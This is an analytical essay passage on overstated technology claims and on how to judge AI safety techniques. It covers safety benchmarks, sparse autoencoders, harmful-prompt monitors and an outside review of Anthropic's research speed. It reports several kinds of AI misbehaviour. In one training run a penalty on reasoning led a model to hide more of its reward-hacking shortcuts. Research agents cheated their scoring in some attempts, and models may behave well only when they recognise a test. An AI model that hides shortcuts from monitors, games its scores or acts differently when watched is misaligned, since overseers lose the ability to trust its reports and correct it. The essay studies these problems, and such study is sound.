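Evgeny Morozov puts more weight on a habit of mind than on incentives. *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow* traces the word "solutionism" to writing about city planning, before Morozov applied it to Silicon Valley. Solutionism is a mindset that can produce one device after another of the kind Weinberg called a technological fix. In *To Save Everything, Click Here*, Morozov (2013) asks what happens to a society that treats political and moral dilemmas as questions of technological efficiency. The New Atlantis' *The Imperfectionist* quotes his view that the driving force is an urge to replace human judgment with "timeless truths produced by algorithms". University staff who treated a detector's score as sufficient proof of misconduct were acting on a similar urge.

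*Evgeny Morozov is Not Impressed* (2013), a reply from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, concedes that people exaggerate what technology can do but argues that this is no reason to stop looking for technical solutions to social problems. It says policymakers should judge each proposal on its merits. It also points out that Morozov praises a radio whose sound gets worse as a household uses more energy, which looks very much like a technical device for changing behaviour.

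In *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, Sætra and Selinger (2024) take a middle position. They distinguish a fix, which is quick and basic, from a solution, which deals with a complex problem and may be neither quick nor easy. By this definition, modern spam filtering is closer to a solution because it combines several methods and needs constant correction.

ITIF is right that a general suspicion of technical remedies would have been a mistake. It might have kept engineers from building PhotoDNA. Morozov's account still helps explain how people mistake a narrow technical problem for the whole social one, but it doesn't explain well who exaggerated. If a shared mindset were the main cause, engineers would probably have made the wildest claims. Some did, including the Full Fact team in 2016. But the claims in C2PA's specifications were more modest than those of its advocates, and OpenAI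 itself published its classifier's poor results. The boldest statements more often came from people who had something to sell or a public to reassure, which fits an explanation based on incentives better.

### When a bold promise is worth making

Discouraging every bold promise could prevent some useful projects from starting. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that people often begin ambitious projects because they underestimate the difficulties, and then find ways round them once committed. Full Fact's history partly supports this. Its promise of full automation accompanied its early funding from Google, and the charity went on to build more modest tools that fact-checkers use daily. But the chatbots that eventually delivered automatic verdicts came from other companies, which had built them for other purposes and without funding tied to the 2016 promise.

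Promoters can also argue that a fix would have worked if its sponsors had kept supporting it. This is sometimes true. Google, for example, stopped showing fact-checkers' verdicts in its search results although the tags still worked. But any promoter can make this argument, whether or not it is true. Pesch (2019) observes in *Democracy versus innovation* that when a promised technology fails, people blame a shortage of money, too much legislation or a society that was not ready, and do not examine the credibility of those who made the promise.

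One can distinguish bad luck from a bad plan by asking what each necessary partner stood to gain when the promise was made. Google had a reason to display fact-checks, since they made its results more useful and outsiders did the checking and tagging. When it stopped, fact-checkers lost real cooperation. Civil, by contrast, needed readers to buy an unfamiliar token to support journalism they could already support with dollars. Hardly anyone had a reason to do that, and a more patient sponsor would not have given them one.

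Other blockchain projects had a milder form of the same weakness. Ken Elefant, an investor, told TechCentral.ie in 2019 that one company could not adopt blockchain and expect a return unless others joined. Slow adoption is likely from the start when each participant benefits only if the others go first and nobody can compel them to. A promoter who makes a large claim for such a project should be able to say who will adopt it first and why.

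AI labels fall between these cases. A platform that displays them has to do engineering work and may annoy people who post AI images, while much of the benefit goes to the wider public. LinkedIn's results show that a willing platform could still do far better than Instagram. From January 2027 California will require large platforms to show provenance data, which will give them a legal reason to cooperate. If labelling then rises sharply, lack of cooperation was a large part of the problem. But if people still misjudge images as often once labels are common, the promise also overstated how much labels improve people's judgment.

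### What has restrained claims

Several kinds of check have corrected or limited claims, at very different speeds.

| Check | Starting point | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer publishes its error rates | OpenAI releases its text classifier, January 2023 | Error rates published at once; tool withdrawn in July | Same day; under six months |
| Developer qualifies its claim | Turnitin launches its AI detector, April 2023 | False positive claim limited to scores above 20% in May | About a month |
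| Independent audit | Meta promises labels, February 2024 | Indicator's first audit, October 2025 | About 20 months |
| Advertising law | Workado's 98% claim, no earlier than ChatGPT's release in November 2022 | FTC settlement, April 2025 | At most 29 months |
| Public conformance list | Companies found C2PA, 2021 | Conformance programme opens, 2025 | About four years |

Developers can correct large claims fastest because they see the error rates first. Whether they do seems to depend partly on how much money they would lose by being honest. OpenAI gave its classifier away, so it lost no sales by admitting that the tool was poor. Turnitin had more to lose and still corrected itself within weeks, though it kept its headline figure for higher scores. Workado's income depended on the accuracy figure it advertised, and it stopped advertising that figure only after a regulator intervened.

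Outside auditors can't test a system until a company releases it, but they can then test it repeatedly. Labelling had improved on most platforms by Indicator's second audit, although the companies may already have been planning those improvements. Claire Wardle, a communications researcher at Cornell University, told Indicator that researchers and regulators need to audit regularly and can't assume that a system works just because a company has launched it.

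A buyer can check a conformance list to see whether a product has passed, but the list covers only the claims that the programme tests. Two listed tools returned opposite results for the same forged Nikon image. Advertising law can force a company to change what it says, as the FTC's order against Workado did, but it acts on one seller at a time and is much less effective against predictions or statements of aims.

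Gartner's blockchain forecast at least gave a number and a date, so it could be checked. Danny O'Brien offered to bet ten bitcoins against it, which was quicker and cheaper than any check in the table, but a bet needs someone willing to take the other side.

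## What the record implies for judging AI safety techniques

In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would mark AI-generated content and test their models for safety. They have since worked on many techniques for keeping models from deceiving users, helping criminals or evading human control. The weak record of labels and detectors doesn't show that these techniques will also disappoint, but it is a good reason to check whether safety tests overstate performance in the same ways. Some do, because they use unrepresentative data, ignore opponents who adapt, set flattering thresholds, test components in isolation or fail to measure the final effect.

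### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety benchmark is a fixed test of some desirable behaviour, such as not repeating common misconceptions. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether such benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general capability. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then gave each model a single capability score, the weighted combination of its results that varied most between models. This score captured about 71% of the variation between models.

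Finally, they compared each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with the models' ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tended to rank lower on safety. For comparison, the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks was 67.5%.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
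|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
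| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |

A high correlation makes possible what Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing", or presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. A company that trains a larger model can expect a better TruthfulQA score even if nobody there worked on truthfulness. Warnings from a benchmark's designers don't necessarily prevent this. BBQ, a test of bias, includes one set of questions only for comparison with the real test, but Google DeepMind still reported results on that set as a measure of safety.

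A model that repeats fewer misconceptions misleads fewer people, whatever caused the improvement. But its score isn't evidence that a particular safety technique works unless researchers compare models of similar capability with and without the technique. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that assigned random scores would have a correlation near zero.

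The models in that study are now very old, and later research shows a less consistent pattern. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares 18 models on tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. The models' rankings varied considerably from test to test, and whether safety appeared to rise with capability depended on the metric. One metric was the share of harmless actions that a model correctly judged harmless, so a model that called everything harmless would get a perfect score. Among the first seven models, those that did better on this metric tended to do worse at resisting harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but among all 18 the correlation was +0.02. With only seven models, a correlation as strong as −0.64 arises by chance more than one time in ten, so the early result was weak evidence of a trade-off.

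*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) extends the comparison to 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same capability usually ranked models in a similar order, but those meant to measure the same safety concept did not. A good result on one safety benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another with the same label. The benchmarks may still be well made, because a concept such as fairness may have several separate parts. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends that designers state what their tests can't measure and develop better measures of probability.

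### Sparse autoencoders and a simpler rival

Some researchers try to make AI safer by working out what happens inside a model. Many of them put effort into sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that translate a model's internal activity into a small number of active "features" chosen from a very large set. Ideally, each feature would correspond to a concept a person could understand. But nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so it was hard to tell how well the translation worked.

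In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the method on the practical task of recognising when a user's prompt asks for something harmful. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, with weights learned from labelled examples. They trained both on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included unfamiliar ways of disguising a harmful request and of making alarming text harmless, such as asking the model only to repeat it in capitals.

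The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single autoencoder feature could not separate harmful from harmless prompts, even in the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

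Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found several tasks where autoencoders looked promising until simpler methods achieved much the same results. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known true features and found that they recovered only 9% of those features.

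Some evidence also favours the method. Smith and colleagues used it to discover that their harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant details, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket, which the linear probe might otherwise have learned to detect. They also pointed to a newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, that had substantially reduced some known faults. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists earlier successes, including the use of features to find and remove bias in a classifier, but notes that each covered a single example and that the comparisons varied in rigour. So sparse autoencoders seem useful for exploring a model or a dataset, but there is little reason so far to rely on them as monitors.

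The Google DeepMind team had put a lot of work into the method and still published results that counted against it. Most of the companies that sold detectors or promised labels left it to outsiders to publish unfavorable results.

### Google's penalty for shortcuts

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer can check it for signs of misconduct such as reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

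Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the monitored model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, matching the 26% rise.

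| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | about 89 | about 80 |
| Not mentioned | about 11 | about 46 |

There would be more shortcuts, and about four times as many would be invisible to a monitor that read only the reasoning, yet a count of suspicious words would fall by more than half. Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech could also improve while the problem got worse.

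This was a small run and not part of any production model, and the signs of shortcuts in its solutions are an imperfect count of the shortcuts it took. Google compared it with a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, in which talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The comparison is good evidence that the penalty suppressed the talk, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra shortcuts, since models may learn more of them during training anyway. Google gave the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, a policy that keeps the reasoning more useful as a warning.

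### Automated fixes for measurable failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a more encouraging result in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each method for about half an hour on one processor and shared the results.

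For each safety benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, the ordinary average would be 50%, but the geometric mean would be only 30%. The geometric mean falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method can't easily succeed by exploiting the quirks of one test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

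The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for flattery) and 96% (for reward hacking). They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. These checks address several of the weaknesses that made deepfake detectors look better in tests than in use.

Comparisons with people need more care. Anthropic announced that the agents had closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers had closed 20%. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck probably inflated it, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The best automated method still beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on. This shows that trying many ideas is effective, but not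 that the agents had better ideas on average.

A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods reported as best came from these attempts. The 2.4% is a minimum, because nobody knows how many cheating attempts the monitor missed.

The main experiments used models with roughly two to seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, the largest of which had only 14 billion. In further trials, agents reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Another agent worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, close to the 72% the released version reached after Anthropic's full training.

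This is evidence that the approach can help with large models. It is weaker than the evidence from small ones, because the agents in these trials were directly improving their scores on the simulated conversations, which the main experiments had used as an independent check. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would persist through extensive further training on other tasks.

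Measurability may be a more serious limit than size. The agents need a score to optimize, and no benchmark exists for a failure nobody has noticed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automating safety research more broadly could convince people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if the research agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues cite this argument, and they chose measurable failures partly to avoid the problem.

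### What developers control

Safeguards on language models have repeatedly failed when testers who knew how the safeguards worked tried to beat them. But AI developers have an advantage that C2PA lacked.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can apply a safeguard to every conversation without asking anyone else to adopt it, update it the same day, and compare results with and without it. Gmail had similar control over its own service, which helped it contain spam. A company loses this advantage when it publishes a model for anyone to download, because users can then remove or bypass safeguards that run outside the model and retrain the model to weaken those within it.

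Despite this advantage, AI safety researchers face a problem that makers of spam filters and deepfake detectors never did, because the system they are testing may recognise the test. A fake video doesn't change when someone runs a detector on it, but a model might behave well only when it appears to be under test. OpenAI has published examples of models reasoning about whether hidden tests exist and whether anyone would catch them breaking an instruction. If a model would misbehave in 10% of situations but recognised four out of five tests and behaved perfectly in those, the tests would show a failure rate of only 2%. In their trials on larger models, Chen and colleagues tried to guard against this by rejecting any method that made a model more likely to notice it was being tested.

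Some failures may also be impossible to undo. Gmail improved partly because millions of people reported the spam it missed, and each mistake did little harm. Nobody wants to improve a safeguard against biological weapons by waiting for reports of what it missed. Developers therefore have to rely more on testing before release, but testing can't easily rule out rare failures. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, there could then be up to 3,000 failures daily, even if the tests were perfectly realistic.

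### What METR could publish about Anthropic

Anyone can check Instagram's AI labels by posting AI images and counting how many it marks, but much of the evidence about AI safety is inside AI companies. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic's safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration as a threshold, because a company whose models improve very quickly may have less time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour.

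Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work, held some 15 interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

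METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is both a legitimate safety concern and a commercial interest, and outsiders can't judge how much each influenced the redactions. But METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

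The public part of the case relies heavily on an index of benchmark scores, which shows an acceleration of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. The public figures are therefore consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling. Anyone who accepts "about twice" as the best estimate is relying largely on METR's judgment of data that outsiders cannot examine.

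That judgment has partly differed from the company's. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

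Outside review therefore caught things the public could not have seen. But the review happened because Anthropic allowed it, and a less willing company could refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as a condition of getting a report at all, but also backed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A legislature or regulator with access to the full evidence could check it without revealing it to the company's competitors.

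### Six questions to ask of a safety claim

The failures of information fixes, together with these studies, suggest six questions:

1. What outcome does the claim promise? Google's penalty reduced talk about shortcuts, which was not the same as reducing shortcuts.
2. At what base rate? The rarer the harm, the more false alarms there will be for each real case.
3. Against whom? A safeguard that stops careless users may not stop an expert, or a model that recognises a test.
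4. On whose data? Results from a developer's own examples may not hold for real users.
5. Who must cooperate? A safeguard that needs other companies to act should come with a reason for them to do so.
6. What result would end the claim? If no possible finding would count against it, no test can support it either.

Suppose a company announces that its automated monitor detects 99% of harmful chatbot conversations and falsely flags only 0.1% of innocent ones. The monitor reads 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful.

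If 100 of 10 million daily conversations are harmful, the monitor catches 99 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 10,000 innocent conversations, so only about 1% of its flags are right. If the company closed an account at every flag, it would penalize users over about 100 innocent conversations for every harmful one.

The same monitor could be an excellent first filter, though. The table assumes a person needs three minutes to review a conversation and works eight hours a day. The last column adds a slower, more careful program that passes on 95% of the harmful conversations it receives and 2% of the innocent ones.

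| | No filter | After the monitor | After a second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations left to review | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Innocent conversations left to review | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 | about 200 |
| Share that are harmful | 0.001% | about 1% | about 32% |
| Reviewers needed | 62,500 | 63 | 2 |

The monitor makes human review feasible. It has to use little compute because it processes everything. The linear probes that did well at Google DeepMind might suit the job, and Smith and colleagues suggested using them this way.

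The improvement from the second program may be smaller than the table shows. The innocent conversations that the monitor wrongly flags are likely to be confusing ones, such as a nurse's questions about lethal doses, and the second program may get them wrong too. If it passed 20% of them on to reviewers instead of 2%, only about 4% of the remaining flags would be right, and the company would need 13 reviewers, which is still manageable.

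A first filter is useful when someone checks its flags before the company takes serious action against a user, when the checking is affordable, and when a late response still helps. A reviewer who reads a conversation the next morning may still stop a fraud that takes weeks to prepare. If the chatbot has already given someone dangerous instructions, the reviewer can close the account but can't take the instructions back. For that kind of harm, the company might have the chatbot refuse as soon as the monitor flags a request. About 10,000 innocent users a day would then get an unnecessary refusal, which is annoying but much less harmful than losing an account.

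The 99% figure needs more scrutiny than the 0.1%, because reviewers can find false alarms by reading the flagged conversations, but missed cases are much harder to find. Suppose there were 1,000 harmful conversations a day and the monitor caught only 99 of them. Reviewers would see the same 99 real cases among about 10,000 false alarms, with no sign of the other 901. If they read unflagged conversations at random, they would have to read about 10,000, on average, to find one missed case.

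The company could instead have testers hold harmful conversations and count how many the monitor catches. It should say who the testers are, because the monitor may catch 99% of conversations when people ask openly and far fewer when they disguise a request or spread it over several accounts. The company could also commit in advance to withdrawing the 99% figure if the monitor misses too many, for example more than 20 of 1,000 test conversations. A monitor that really catches 99% would miss about ten on average, and would miss more than 20 in fewer than one in 500 such tests.

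The monitor does well on cooperation because the company controls the service and can run the monitor without help from other firms. It is harder to establish that the monitor prevents harm, as promised. Someone refused by one chatbot can try another, so 99 detected conversations may mean far fewer than 99 prevented harms. The company can claim to detect misuse of its own service, but it would need different evidence to show that it has made an attack less likely.

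### Partial safeguards and the cost of waiting

Gathering all this evidence takes time, and delay can do harm. If the monitor works as described, each day without it leaves 99 more harmful conversations undetected, or about 18,000 over six months. A company that doesn't want to pay for safeguards could also use high standards as an excuse not to adopt them. Before PhotoDNA, technology companies spent years asking for a near-perfect tool while doing nothing about images of child abuse.

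The objection is a good reason not to require proof before anyone may use a safeguard. But the questions are about what a company may claim, and a company can use a safeguard while claiming very little for it. It could start the monitor tomorrow, send the flags only to human reviewers, and say that it doesn't yet know how much misuse the monitor misses. It would then get evidence from actual use, where evidence about detectors and labels was most lacking. Publishing error rates isn't always enough, since some teachers reportedly relied on OpenAI's text classifier even though its error rates were public. With the monitor, the company can also limit who sees the flags and what they may do with them.

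How much proof a safeguard needs should depend on what people will do because they trust it. Suppose a chatbot has 100 harmful conversations a day, and a new monitor stops about half of them. That is a clear improvement, even if nobody knows the exact rate. Now suppose the company relies on the monitor to justify releasing a more powerful model that attracts 300 harmful conversations a day. Stopping half would leave 150, more than before the monitor was introduced, and each might do greater damage. Before releasing that model, the company should have to show that the monitor works against skilled opponents and let outsiders examine the evidence.
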